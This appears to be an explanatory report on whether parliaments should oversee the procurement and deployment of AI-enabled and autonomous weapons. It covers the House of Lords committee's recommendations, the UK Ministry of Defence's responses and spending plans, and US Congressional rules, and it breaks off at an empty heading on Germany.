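# Should parliaments oversee the procurement and deployment of AI-enabled weapons?

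## What could parliamentary oversight mean, and what did the House of Lords committee ask for?

Parliamentary oversight of weapons means that a legislature authorises, monitors and judges what a government buys for its armed forces and how those forces use it. In most democracies, ministers choose the weapons and command the troops, while parliament grants the money and holds ministers to account. Governments now buy weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find, select or attack targets, and legislatures and defence ministries disagree about whether this arrangement still gives parliaments enough say.

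The technology makes the division harder to maintain because it moves part of the decision to attack away from the battlefield. A soldier with a rifle chooses a target on the spot, but with some newer weapons much of the choice depends on earlier work: the data developers used to train the software, the target profile they gave it, and the limits of time and area a commander set before launch. A parliament that debates only whether to send troops does so after some of these choices have been made. Software also changes after purchase, through updates or, in some designs, through learning in the field, so a weapon may later behave differently than it did when ministers signed the contract.

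An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Definitions vary, and the UK has declined to adopt an official one. An AWS need not contain AI. One witness told a House of Lords inquiry, in a transcript from UK Parliament, that a mine would count as "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system", as would some air defence systems on warships. The witness's test was whether the system itself triggers the strike by matching what its sensors detect to a general target profile. An AI-enabled weapon system is any weapon in which AI performs some function, whether or not a person approves each attack. A weapon whose AI marks likely tanks on a screen for an operator, who then decides whether to fire, is AI-enabled but is not an AWS. The choice of term matters politically. In another transcript from UK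 Parliament, Professor Christian Enemark observed that the Government seemed more comfortable with a policy on AI-enabled weapons than with one on AWS.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, among other things. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This check is called an Article 36 review. Many governments and campaigners also want meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. The UK Ministry of Defence says it meets this standard through "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning human control whose kind and timing vary with the weapon and the setting. Its *Government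 response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives the example of a high-speed air defence system, which might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

### Three kinds of oversight, at three points

Prior approval is a legislature's power to permit or refuse a purchase or deployment before it happens. An information right entitles a legislature to learn of a decision, by report, notification or closed briefing, but not to stop it. Scrutiny after the event consists of audits, inquiries and questions after a decision has taken effect. Each can apply when a ministry buys a weapon, when lawyers and engineers review and test it, or when forces use it in operations.

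| | Purchase | Legal review and testing | Use in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior approval** | Members vote on a contract before ministers sign it | Members must consent before a weapon enters service | Members vote before forces take the weapon into a conflict |
| **Information right** | Ministers notify a committee of a planned purchase, or publish what they spend | Ministers show a committee how they review weapons, or share the results | Ministers report where forces have deployed the weapon and under what rules |
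| **Scrutiny after the event** | Auditors examine cost and performance | A committee inquires into a weapon that entered service with inadequate tests | A committee inquires into a strike that killed civilians |

Only prior approval lets a parliament stop a purchase or deployment against the government's will. But members need information to use that power well, since they can hardly judge a system if they know nothing about its failure rate. A right to information can itself influence decisions if it applies early enough. A committee can only criticise a contract it learns about a year after signing, but if it learns beforehand, it can object and the minister may choose to change the terms.

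### What the UK Parliament can already do

The UK Parliament has strong powers over defence as a whole but weak ones over any particular weapon. The House of Commons, the elected chamber, approves the Ministry of Defence's funding each year in broad totals, so a member who objects to one drone programme cannot vote against it separately. Parliament also passes an Armed Forces Bill, normally every five years. According to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*, this gives Parliament's consent to a standing military. Neither power is a practical check on a single AI-enabled weapon, because refusing the funding or the bill would stop much more than that weapon.

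Members of both houses can question ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a peer asking in September 2022 what the Ministry of Defence would do to elaborate on "context appropriate human involvement", so that officers had guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. On 12 October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply eight days later, published in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution, an international process on responsible military AI, and work with NATO. A written question puts a minister's position on the record, but the minister decides how much detail to give. The public can also petition Parliament for a debate. Bailey's petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, opened in October 2026.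 The Government must respond to such a petition at 10,000 signatures, and Parliament will consider a debate at 100,000.

Select committees can examine procurement in more depth, taking evidence and making recommendations that the Government must answer but need not follow. The Commons Defence Committee had called the ministry's procurement system "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous", with "very poor accountability". UK Parliament's transcript shows the chair of the Lords inquiry reading those words to James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, who agreed that procurement was "a very live issue". The National Audit Office, which audits departments on Parliament's behalf, can examine whether a weapons programme gives value for money, but the law that created it bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives. It could therefore report that an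 autonomous drone was late and over budget, but could not question the policy of acquiring one.

Parliament comes closest to prior approval when a government plans to send forces into action. Even then, Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?* quotes the Lords Constitution Committee's finding that Parliament has "no legal role in authorising or approving" the use of forces overseas. Ministers hold that authority under the royal prerogative, a set of Crown powers. Since 2011, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, governments have accepted a convention that MPs get the chance to debate military action unless an emergency makes a debate impossible. The convention is in the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how government works. In a Lords debate in November 2013, a speaker described it as an opportunity to debate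 "before troops are committed" and set out options for formalising it, including a detailed Commons resolution (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

The convention has sometimes had force. On 29 August 2013 the Commons rejected intervention in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. Strong notes in *Does Parliament decide on war?* that no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782. Yet ministers interpret the exceptions themselves. The Institute for Government lists three actions taken without a prior vote: a deployment to Mali in 2013, strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities in 2018 and strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024. The Houthi strikes had been under consideration for some days, so the emergency exception applied only loosely. William Hague, then foreign secretary, promised in 2011 to write the convention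 into law or a resolution, but the Government later dropped the idea.

The convention also does not require ministers to say which AI-enabled weapons the forces will carry or how those weapons were tested, because it applies to the decision to use force. No statute gives Parliament a vote on an individual weapon, though governments have chosen to hold such votes, as they did in 2007 and 2016 on replacing the Trident nuclear submarines. A backbench bill in the 2024–26 session, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, proposed to require parliamentary approval before ministers deployed forces or "military equipment" for armed conflict. Its long title covers deployment and the use of British bases by other countries, but not purchase or testing.

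### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, set up its Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, as Computer Weekly reported. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer with a long interest in AI, had suggested it. The Lords appoint special inquiry committees like this one to study a single subject, and each ceases to exist once it has reported, so the committee could not check what ministers did with its advice.

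The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, had spent six years in the 1980s as clerk of the Commons Defence Committee and later became the Commons' most senior official. The members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces. PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare* praised the members' "remarkable range of relevant knowledge and experience". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) was less enthusiastic. The campaign group, which gave evidence to the inquiry, thought that the panel came entirely from the political and military establishment and that some members at times had difficulty with the technical concepts. It also thought that the members' standing would make their criticisms difficult for the Government to sidestep, which is fair because few of them could be seen as opponents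 of the armed forces.

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, by Drone Wars UK's count. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, said he had been warning about them since 2007, and Professor Kenneth Payne discussed deterrence and escalation. One session covered accountability, capability and transparency, with computer scientists including Dame Muffy Calder and Gopal Ramchurn. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*. The Ministry of Defence gave oral and written evidence and held closed briefings for members, so the committee had itself received sensitive material in private.

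The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The ministry had promised in 2022 to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI, but the committee found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", a phrase repeated in UK Parliament's press notice, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee accepted that AWS could bring greater speed, efficiency and accuracy and might reduce casualties, but thought the net effect was hard to determine. It wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, an international agreement prohibiting systems that cannot comply with IHL, and a British-led effort to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. It did not ask the UK to renounce AWS. A later select committee studying defence AI chose not to duplicate the Lords' work on AWS, according to its report for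 UK Parliament.

### What the committee asked for

*Proceed with Caution* contains 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence reprinted all of them in its response. Several would change what Parliament and other outsiders can know about AI-enabled weapons.

The Government had no definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), so the committee first asked it to adopt two "without further delay" (paragraph 54). "Fully" autonomous systems would be those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" and can do so "without further intervention by an operator". "Partially" autonomous systems would have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or attacking a target. The second definition is so wide that it could include target-recognition software whose suggestions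 a person must approve, and so could cover many AI-enabled weapons. The ministry had told the inquiry, in written evidence quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), that a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated". The committee answered that other states had managed to define AWS flexibly, without tying the definition to a particular technology. It was concerned that the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without a definition. Parliament would also need one to decide which weapons any reporting duty or vote on AWS would cover.

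In paragraph 17, the committee calls on the ministry to publish annual spending on AI in defence in its regular statistical bulletins, because outsiders otherwise could not judge whether the amount was appropriate or compare it with other countries' spending. A yearly total would help a parliamentary committee decide what to ask, but it would not show which weapons the money had bought.

The committee was more critical of the ministry's procurement. It had heard that procurement lacked accountability, that the ministry was short of capability in software and data, and that it offered specialists around half of what commercial employers paid. The committee said that fixing this might take "revolutionary change", and "if so, so be it; but time is short." In paragraph 236, it proposed an independent committee of experienced executives to overhaul the procurement of defence AI. The executives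 would recommend how to set objectives and clear criteria for a system in advance, and how to monitor and enforce the criteria after deployment, including through regular independent audits of the AI. Suppliers would have to support their software throughout its life. These measures would keep a weapon under review after the contract is signed, but the Government would appoint the executives, and the recommendation does not require them to report to Parliament.

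The committee made a more direct demand about legal review. In paragraph 183 it said the Government "must demonstrate to Parliament" that it has an effective system of Article 36 reviews for AI-enabled AWS. It singled out weapons that keep learning and changing their behaviour after deployment. A review assesses a weapon as it is at the time, so its conclusion may no longer hold if the weapon later changes how it selects targets. The committee therefore wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. It also warned that testing an AWS against every situation it might meet "may be impossible", and asked for standards on testing, data quality and human-machine interaction. Paragraph 183 would require the Government to show Parliament that the review system works, but not to share the review of any particular weapon.

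Paragraphs 247 and 248 deal with outside advice. The ministry had set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, chaired by the ministry's second most senior official, and the panel had met six times by early 2024. The ministry described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee replied that "we have not found this yet to be the case". It asked the government to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report, and to widen the panel's remit to cover ethics in armed conflict and in the development and use of AWS. Publication would let members of Parliament see what advice ministers had received and question them about any they had not followed.

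Paragraph 250 deals with Parliament. The text leading up to it, which Drone Wars UK quotes, places Parliament "at the centre of decision-making" on AWS. As a description of British law, this overstates Parliament's role, because ministers take the decisions. The committee's own summary is plainer and, on any ordinary reading, calls for Parliament to have more influence than it had. It lists "enhancing the role of Parliament in decision making on autonomous weapons" as part of democratic endorsement, along with better public understanding and continued public confidence.

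The committee proposed a more modest remedy. It said the Government must "allow sufficient space in the Parliamentary timetable" and give Parliament and its select committees enough information to scrutinise AI policy effectively. The committee accepted that some of this information might be highly sensitive, but said there were established ways of handling such material and that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". Parliamentary time would be a real concession, because the Government controls most of the business of the Commons and party managers arrange much of the business of the Lords. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lord Lisvane began by thanking the business managers for finding an early slot (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The motion was only to take note of the report, so it did not commit ministers to any action.

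Only two other recommendations mention Parliament. One is the recommendation on Article 36 reviews, and the other is that ministers should demonstrate that they can defend citizens against AWS held by non-state groups. All three would require the Government to tell or show Parliament something. None of the 36 recommendations proposes a vote on a weapon, a power to delay a contract, or a duty to notify a committee before buying. This is consistent with the larger ambition if "role in decision making" means influence through argument, which is how select committees usually work. But the committee had also said that oversight depends on Parliament's ability "to anticipate issues rather than reacting after the event", and for that Parliament needs information before the decision. Paragraph 250 sets no deadline, names no documents, and leaves ministers to judge how much information is enough.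 They could therefore endorse the principle, as they did in February 2024, without giving up control over any purchase or deployment.

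## How did the Ministry of Defence answer, and what has Parliament gained since?

The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2024, less than three months after the committee reported. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the ministry agreed that only people can be accountable for the use of weapons, that operators need proper training and that AI-enabled weapons need rigorous tests. It refused to define AWS. It usually endorsed the aim of recommendations meant to help Parliament and other outsiders see what the ministry was doing, but left the method for later.

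### The argument over a definition

The ministry said it did not intend to adopt an official definition of AWS "at this time". During the inquiry it had argued that a definition might soon be out of date, but its main reason was now diplomatic. It said that people in debates about autonomous weapons tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain types of system. It believed this would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible moment, with Russia at war in Ukraine. The ministry expected adversaries to use legal instruments to restrain British research while they went on developing unsafe weapons themselves. It also thought that IHL already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee.

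The ministry also made the technical objection that the committee's definition covers what a weapon can do, whatever limits its users place on it. A drone that can choose and attack targets by itself could count as fully autonomous even if the forces have set it to wait for a person's approval each time, and a treaty based on that definition might ban it. This criticism is fair, but the ministry could have addressed it by proposing a definition based on how forces configure and use a weapon.

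Peers discussed the ministry's refusal to define AWS when they debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Lisvane was "not convinced" by the ministry and thought a future-proof definition was possible. Lord Browne said even a provisional one would help, because outsiders otherwise had to guess at the Government's thinking. He compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour". He also cited Professor Taddeo's evidence that the present vagueness lets unscrupulous states develop AWS without describing them that way. Earl Attlee, a Conservative, was relaxed about the refusal because a definition might exclude unanticipated developments. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, thought the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to talk to partners,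 including industry, and asked whether the minister would consider an agreed framework instead.

The Earl of Minto, replying as defence minister, held to the February position. He said that IHL already governs AWS, so a definition would not strengthen their lawful use, and that states that disregard the law could exploit one in negotiations. For the same reason he rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement on lethal AWS, which he said would be "a gift to our adversaries". The UK was still taking part in international talks. It had co-sponsored draft articles on AWS in March 2023 and wanted discussions to continue in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The UK was therefore already helping to draft rules for AWS, which weakens the argument that defining them was too risky.

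The lack of a definition also makes ministers' assurances hard to check. Minto told peers that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Earlier in the same debate, Lord Hamilton of Epsom had said that Phalanx, a defensive system on most of the Royal Navy's major ships, can identify incoming targets and fire on them entirely automatically. Both statements can be true only if Phalanx falls outside the minister's idea of "fully autonomous", perhaps because it defends a ship against missiles and does not seek out people. A definition would let members of Parliament check whether it does fall outside. Another member of the committee argued that the Government could give the assurance only because there was no definition.

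### Accountability without a mechanism

The ministry was more positive about Parliament itself, calling effective accountability to Parliament "of paramount importance" and promising to keep engaging with select committees. As an example, it cited the evidence and private briefings it had given the Lords inquiry. That was a poor guide to future engagement, since the committee that received the briefings no longer existed. For classified programmes, the ministry said it would share "suitable information" with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", which it did not name. It did not respond to the request for more parliamentary time.

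The committee had wanted the Government to show Parliament that its Article 36 reviews could cope with AI. The Ministry of Defence described legal review as iterative and said that a new review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. It did not say how large a change would have to be, or what would trigger a new review of a weapon that learns in the field without an update. The ministry conceded that such weapons might pose particular challenges and said it was working on these with experts and allies. It promised to remain transparent with Parliament and again cited the evidence and briefings it had already given.

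On defending citizens against AWS held by non-state groups, the ministry described the work of the Home Office's Counter-Drones Unit but did not offer Parliament a report on it. On public engagement, the ministry said that defence does not generally consult or poll the public.

In the April debate Lisvane said the Government had accepted the recommendation on parliamentary accountability but "seemingly make no effort to show how accountability would be achieved". He gave the response as a whole "two cheers", welcoming its commitment to human control and its review of the ethics panel, among other things. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, was harsher, calling the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", according to Parallel Parliament. He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and he asked the minister to suggest a structure for it. Minto answered that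 the ministry took the views of both houses "most seriously" and thought it important to be open to challenge from Parliament. He did not suggest a structure for Mitchell's review or explain how the accountability Lisvane wanted would work.

### What the ministry has delivered

The ministry was quickest to keep the promises that only required it to publish something. The table also covers the Defence Investment Plan, the four-year spending plan that the Government published in June 2026.

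| Recommendation | Answer in February 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define AWS | Refused | No official definition |
| Publish annual spending on AI | Hard to isolate, but the ministry was exploring solutions | Ministers have given figures piecemeal, in a 2024 debate and for selected programmes in the 2026 plan |
| Give Parliament enough time and information | Agreed in principle, with no new mechanism | The ministry must report each year on the investment plan, starting by July 2027 |
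| Set out how the ministry will apply its ethical principles | Promised a detailed policy | The ministry published the policy, JSP 936, in 2024 |
| Open up the ethics panel | Promised minutes, membership and terms of reference | The ministry published all three by April 2024 |
| Set up an independent body on AI procurement | Promised to examine options | A National Armaments Director is in post, but inside the ministry |

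The ministry said it would be "extremely challenging" to produce an authoritative total for AI spending because most military AI is part of something larger. It compared the task to putting a price on the AI in a smartphone. It was looking for "medium-term solutions", and Commercial X, its unit for buying digital technology faster, was to help make AI a separate category of spending. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbench peer, agreed that AI would become impossible to separate in the accounts.

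Yet Minto did give some figures in the debate, in answer to another peer. He said spending on AI research had tripled over three years to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and totalled £115 million over the whole period. He put AI activity outside research at nearer £400 million, but gave no period for that figure and no list of projects, so members could not track it or compare it with other countries' spending. Still, his answer showed that a rough estimate was possible, and giving one every year would have met much of the committee's request.

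The ministry conceded that it had "more to do" on the transparency of its ethics panel, and by the April debate it had published the minutes of all six meetings. It said the panel's remit already covered AWS. In September 2023 the panel had considered how three research projects had tried to apply the ministry's ethical principles. The ministry was also studying whether independent experts could examine sensitive cases, and whether to report regularly on the panel's advice. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI, describes the panel's purpose as the 2024 response did, as advice and challenge on "principles, policies and frameworks". Publishing the minutes lets members of Parliament see what the panel discussed, but it does not require ministers to consult the panel about any particular weapon.

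JSP 936, "Dependable AI", is one of the Joint Service Publications, the ministry's policy documents for all the armed forces and its civilian staff. Before publishing it, the ministry said the document would set out who is accountable for AI, what processes teams must follow and how they must report. A select committee can use these public rules to ask whether a given project complied. But the ministry described the reporting as something to put in place "across Defence", which suggests that the reports go up its own hierarchy and not to Parliament.

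The ministry gave its vaguest answer to the proposal for an independent committee on procurement, saying it would examine options for outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". It would also consider making suppliers disclose more about their AI models, including their data and training, which matters to Parliament because ministers cannot pass on what suppliers have not told them. The clearest change since then came from Labour, which won the general election of July 2024. Baroness Anderson had said in the April debate that a Labour government would appoint a National Armaments Director to lead on procurement. By July 2026 Rupert Pearce held the post and was a witness before MPs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). MPs can now question a named official, but he works inside the ministry and so is not the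 independent check the Lords committee wanted.

### The Commons committee asks for speed

With the Lords committee gone, the Commons Defence Committee was the obvious body to follow up its report. This permanent select committee examines the ministry's spending, administration and policy. One of its sub-committees had already begun an inquiry into defence AI, and in February and March 2024 it questioned ministers, officials, researchers and companies including Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The election interrupted the inquiry, but the new committee finished it and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on 10 January 2025.

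The sub-committee invited no evidence on how to keep lethal AI safe and accountable because it had chosen not to repeat the Lords' work. Emma Lewell-Buck told the Commons this when she presented the report three days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

Both committees found a gap between what the ministry promised and what it did, but the Lords were worried about safeguards and the MPs about pace. The MPs thought the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. They urged it to become more comfortable with risk, develop technology in faster cycles, and remove the obstacles that complex procurement and slow security clearance created for smaller companies. They had reason to be impatient, because some Ukrainian drones were already using AI to identify and attack targets where jamming disrupted the link to their pilots.

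The Defence Committee also found little public research on the size of Britain's defence AI sector, so it relied on a consultancy's estimate of about £285 million in 2023. It cited a witness's estimate that the UK invested twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. The Lords had hoped that official spending figures would make such comparisons easier.

The MPs were sensible not to duplicate a long and recent inquiry, but as a result neither committee went back to check what ministers had done about AWS. The Government replied to the MPs in April 2025, and the committee published the reply as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The money for faster adoption came the following year.

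### The Defence Investment Plan

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, commits £298 billion to defence over four years, including more than £5 billion for autonomous systems. Of this, £1.5 billion is for a "Hybrid Navy" of crewed ships and uncrewed vessels, and £1.6 billion is for drones and Project ASGARD, an AI-enabled targeting system for the Army. The RAF will develop autonomous jets to fly alongside its fighters. The plan also includes £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, which will use AI and other software to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Jarvis, the defence secretary, told the Commons that day in his statement *Defence Investment Plan* that the web would shorten the time from decision to strike.

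It is hard to tell how much of this money will buy AWS. The ministry describes the £5 billion as funding for "autonomous systems" in the plan's summary, but for "advanced uncrewed systems" in the foreword. Jarvis told MPs it would pay for strike, protector and surveillance drones. These terms are not interchangeable, because a pilot may steer an uncrewed aircraft by remote control, and an autonomous aircraft may carry no weapon. The RAF's StormShroud, for example, pictured in Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026), helps fighter pilots by "blinding enemy radars". Without a definition of AWS, an MP who wanted to know what Britain was spending on them would first have to get ministers to agree on what to count.

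MPs had been asking for the plan for months. In February 2026 the chairs of the Defence and Public Accounts committees wrote to demand a publication timetable and a date for parliamentary scrutiny (Naval Today, *UK*, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee warned in June that the delay risked "squandering the opportunities provided by advances in technology" (Saunders, *No-show defence plan is embarrassing Britain in front of allies*, 2026). Rumours then spread that ministers would publish the plan on Friday 12 June, when the Commons would not be sitting. The Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, said this would be "an utter disgrace" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Defence Committee's chair, Tan Dhesi, asked for an announcement in the chamber, with full details of what the Government would fund and when (Parallel Parliament, *Defence Investment Plan Debate*, 2026).

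Dhesi got the announcement in the chamber, but on the morning of publication MPs still had no copy of the plan, while Sky was already reporting on it. Westminster Brief's *Speaker's Statement* (2026) records that Hoyle had been told the document was market-sensitive, and that he asked why, in that case, it had been "everywhere but this House". The plan had changed in the preceding weeks because of an argument inside government. Jarvis told MPs that his predecessor had been unable to support an earlier version, and that he had since secured another £1.5 billion and moved £1 billion within the plan to reflect modern warfare. MPs could question him about these choices, but a ministerial statement does not end in a vote.

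Three committees held hearings in July. The Defence Committee heard from two of the people who had conducted the Strategic Defence Review, on which the plan was based (*One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026). The next day, the Treasury Committee questioned defence and Treasury ministers together (*Defence spending and finance*, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee then examined whether the plan was affordable, with the head of the National Audit Office present. This scrutiny was prompt but began after ministers had settled the plan.

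Parliament's most definite gain is an annual update from the ministry, which must report each year before the summer recess on its progress and any changes to its investment plans. The Lords committee wanted this kind of right to information, but the update partly replaces the Equipment Plan, which the ministry used to publish and the National Audit Office examined. According to *The Curious Case of the Delayed Investment Plan*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, these plans grew less detailed until the ministry could not produce detailed figures at all. The last full plan the auditors examined covered 2022 to 2032.

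The new updates will be particularly important for AI because the Ministry of Defence has left some of its money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. That is reasonable when drones change so quickly, but it means that MPs cannot yet examine some of the choices. Before work on a new capability begins, the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior official, must now judge that it is affordable and deliverable. Parliament has no part in that judgement, which covers budgets and delivery but not human control or legal review.

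Those subjects still come up mainly when individual members raise them. In a Lords debate on AI and society on 5 June 2026, Baroness Helic warned that developers were building systems that could select and attack targets with less and less human intervention. She said people increasingly recognised that autonomous weapons might be as significant a threshold as nuclear weapons (UK Defence Journal, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*, 2026). In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an October article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raised concerns about human control.

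In that month's written answer to Stuart Anderson on regulating military AI, published by UK Parliament, the minister referred to "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention a treaty on AWS. That fits the position Minto had defended two and a half years earlier under a different government.

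## What powers do other legislatures have, and how have they used them?

The US Congress and the German Bundestag can refuse to fund a particular weapon, which the House of Commons cannot do in practice. Congress has the wider powers, because it decides defence spending programme by programme and the president does not control its votes. The Bundestag has a more precise power, because its budget committee votes on individual contracts. The European Parliament and the French, Belgian and Dutch parliaments have mostly had to rely on persuasion, though the European Parliament helped write one binding limit into EU funding law.

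### United States

Congress controls weapons mainly through two annual laws. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorises spending, and an appropriations act supplies the money. Members can cut a programme, fund one the Pentagon did not request, forbid spending on a given activity, or withhold money until they get information. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's NDAA for 2027, has a section limiting certain funds until the Pentagon supplies information about the small-drone industry. Another section limits the travel budget of the defence secretary's office, which gives officials a personal reason to satisfy Congress.

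Congress has less control over deployment. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises the action. Presidents of both parties have disputed or worked around this limit.

The main American rules on AWS are in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review and approve an AWS before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in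 the second. Many weapons are exempt, including drones that attack only targets an operator has selected, which count as semi-autonomous, and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

The directive's definition of an AWS is close to the one the Lords committee proposed for fully autonomous systems, and a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress uses similar wording. The definition has not ended disagreement over the term. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what it means, and wanted the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again. But the US has had an official definition since 2012 and has not accepted a treaty ban, which weakens the British ministry's argument that adopting a definition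 would be a step towards prohibition.

Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to keep it informed. The NDAA for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, until 2029, on the lethal AWS that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. Through the notifications, members mostly learn of decisions officials have already made. The notification duties still matter more than similar duties would in Britain, because members who dislike a waiver can try to cut the weapon's funding the following year.

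In practice, Congress has often pushed for more autonomy. In the NDAA for 2001, it set a goal of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $92 billion above the Pentagon's request for priorities that included munitions and drones.

Some members of Congress wanted firmer rules in 2026 because the Pentagon was loosening its own. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.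 On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of the changes, but only after it has made them.

Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an NDAA that would put much of the directive into law. A Republican majority accepted text that was based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and included substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff had proposed separate design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

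As Liang described it, the committee's text would make the senior review a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in an incident repository. An independent testing office would check how systems perform against an adversary that adapts, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AWS, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

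The House version is weaker. The House Armed Services Committee proposed an AI incident reporting programme and told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems, but left the Pentagon more freedom to decide the policy's content.

The AWS provisions had support in both parties, but the bill containing them stalled over the war in Iran and voting rules, and neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and Republicans had tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The last Senate action recorded in LegiScan's *National Defense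 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another attempt to take up the bill, on 27 July. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging members to include strong safeguards.

The Senate bill includes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Senate Armed Services Committee said it was "permitting". On 30 September, before Congress had finished the bill, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

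### Germany

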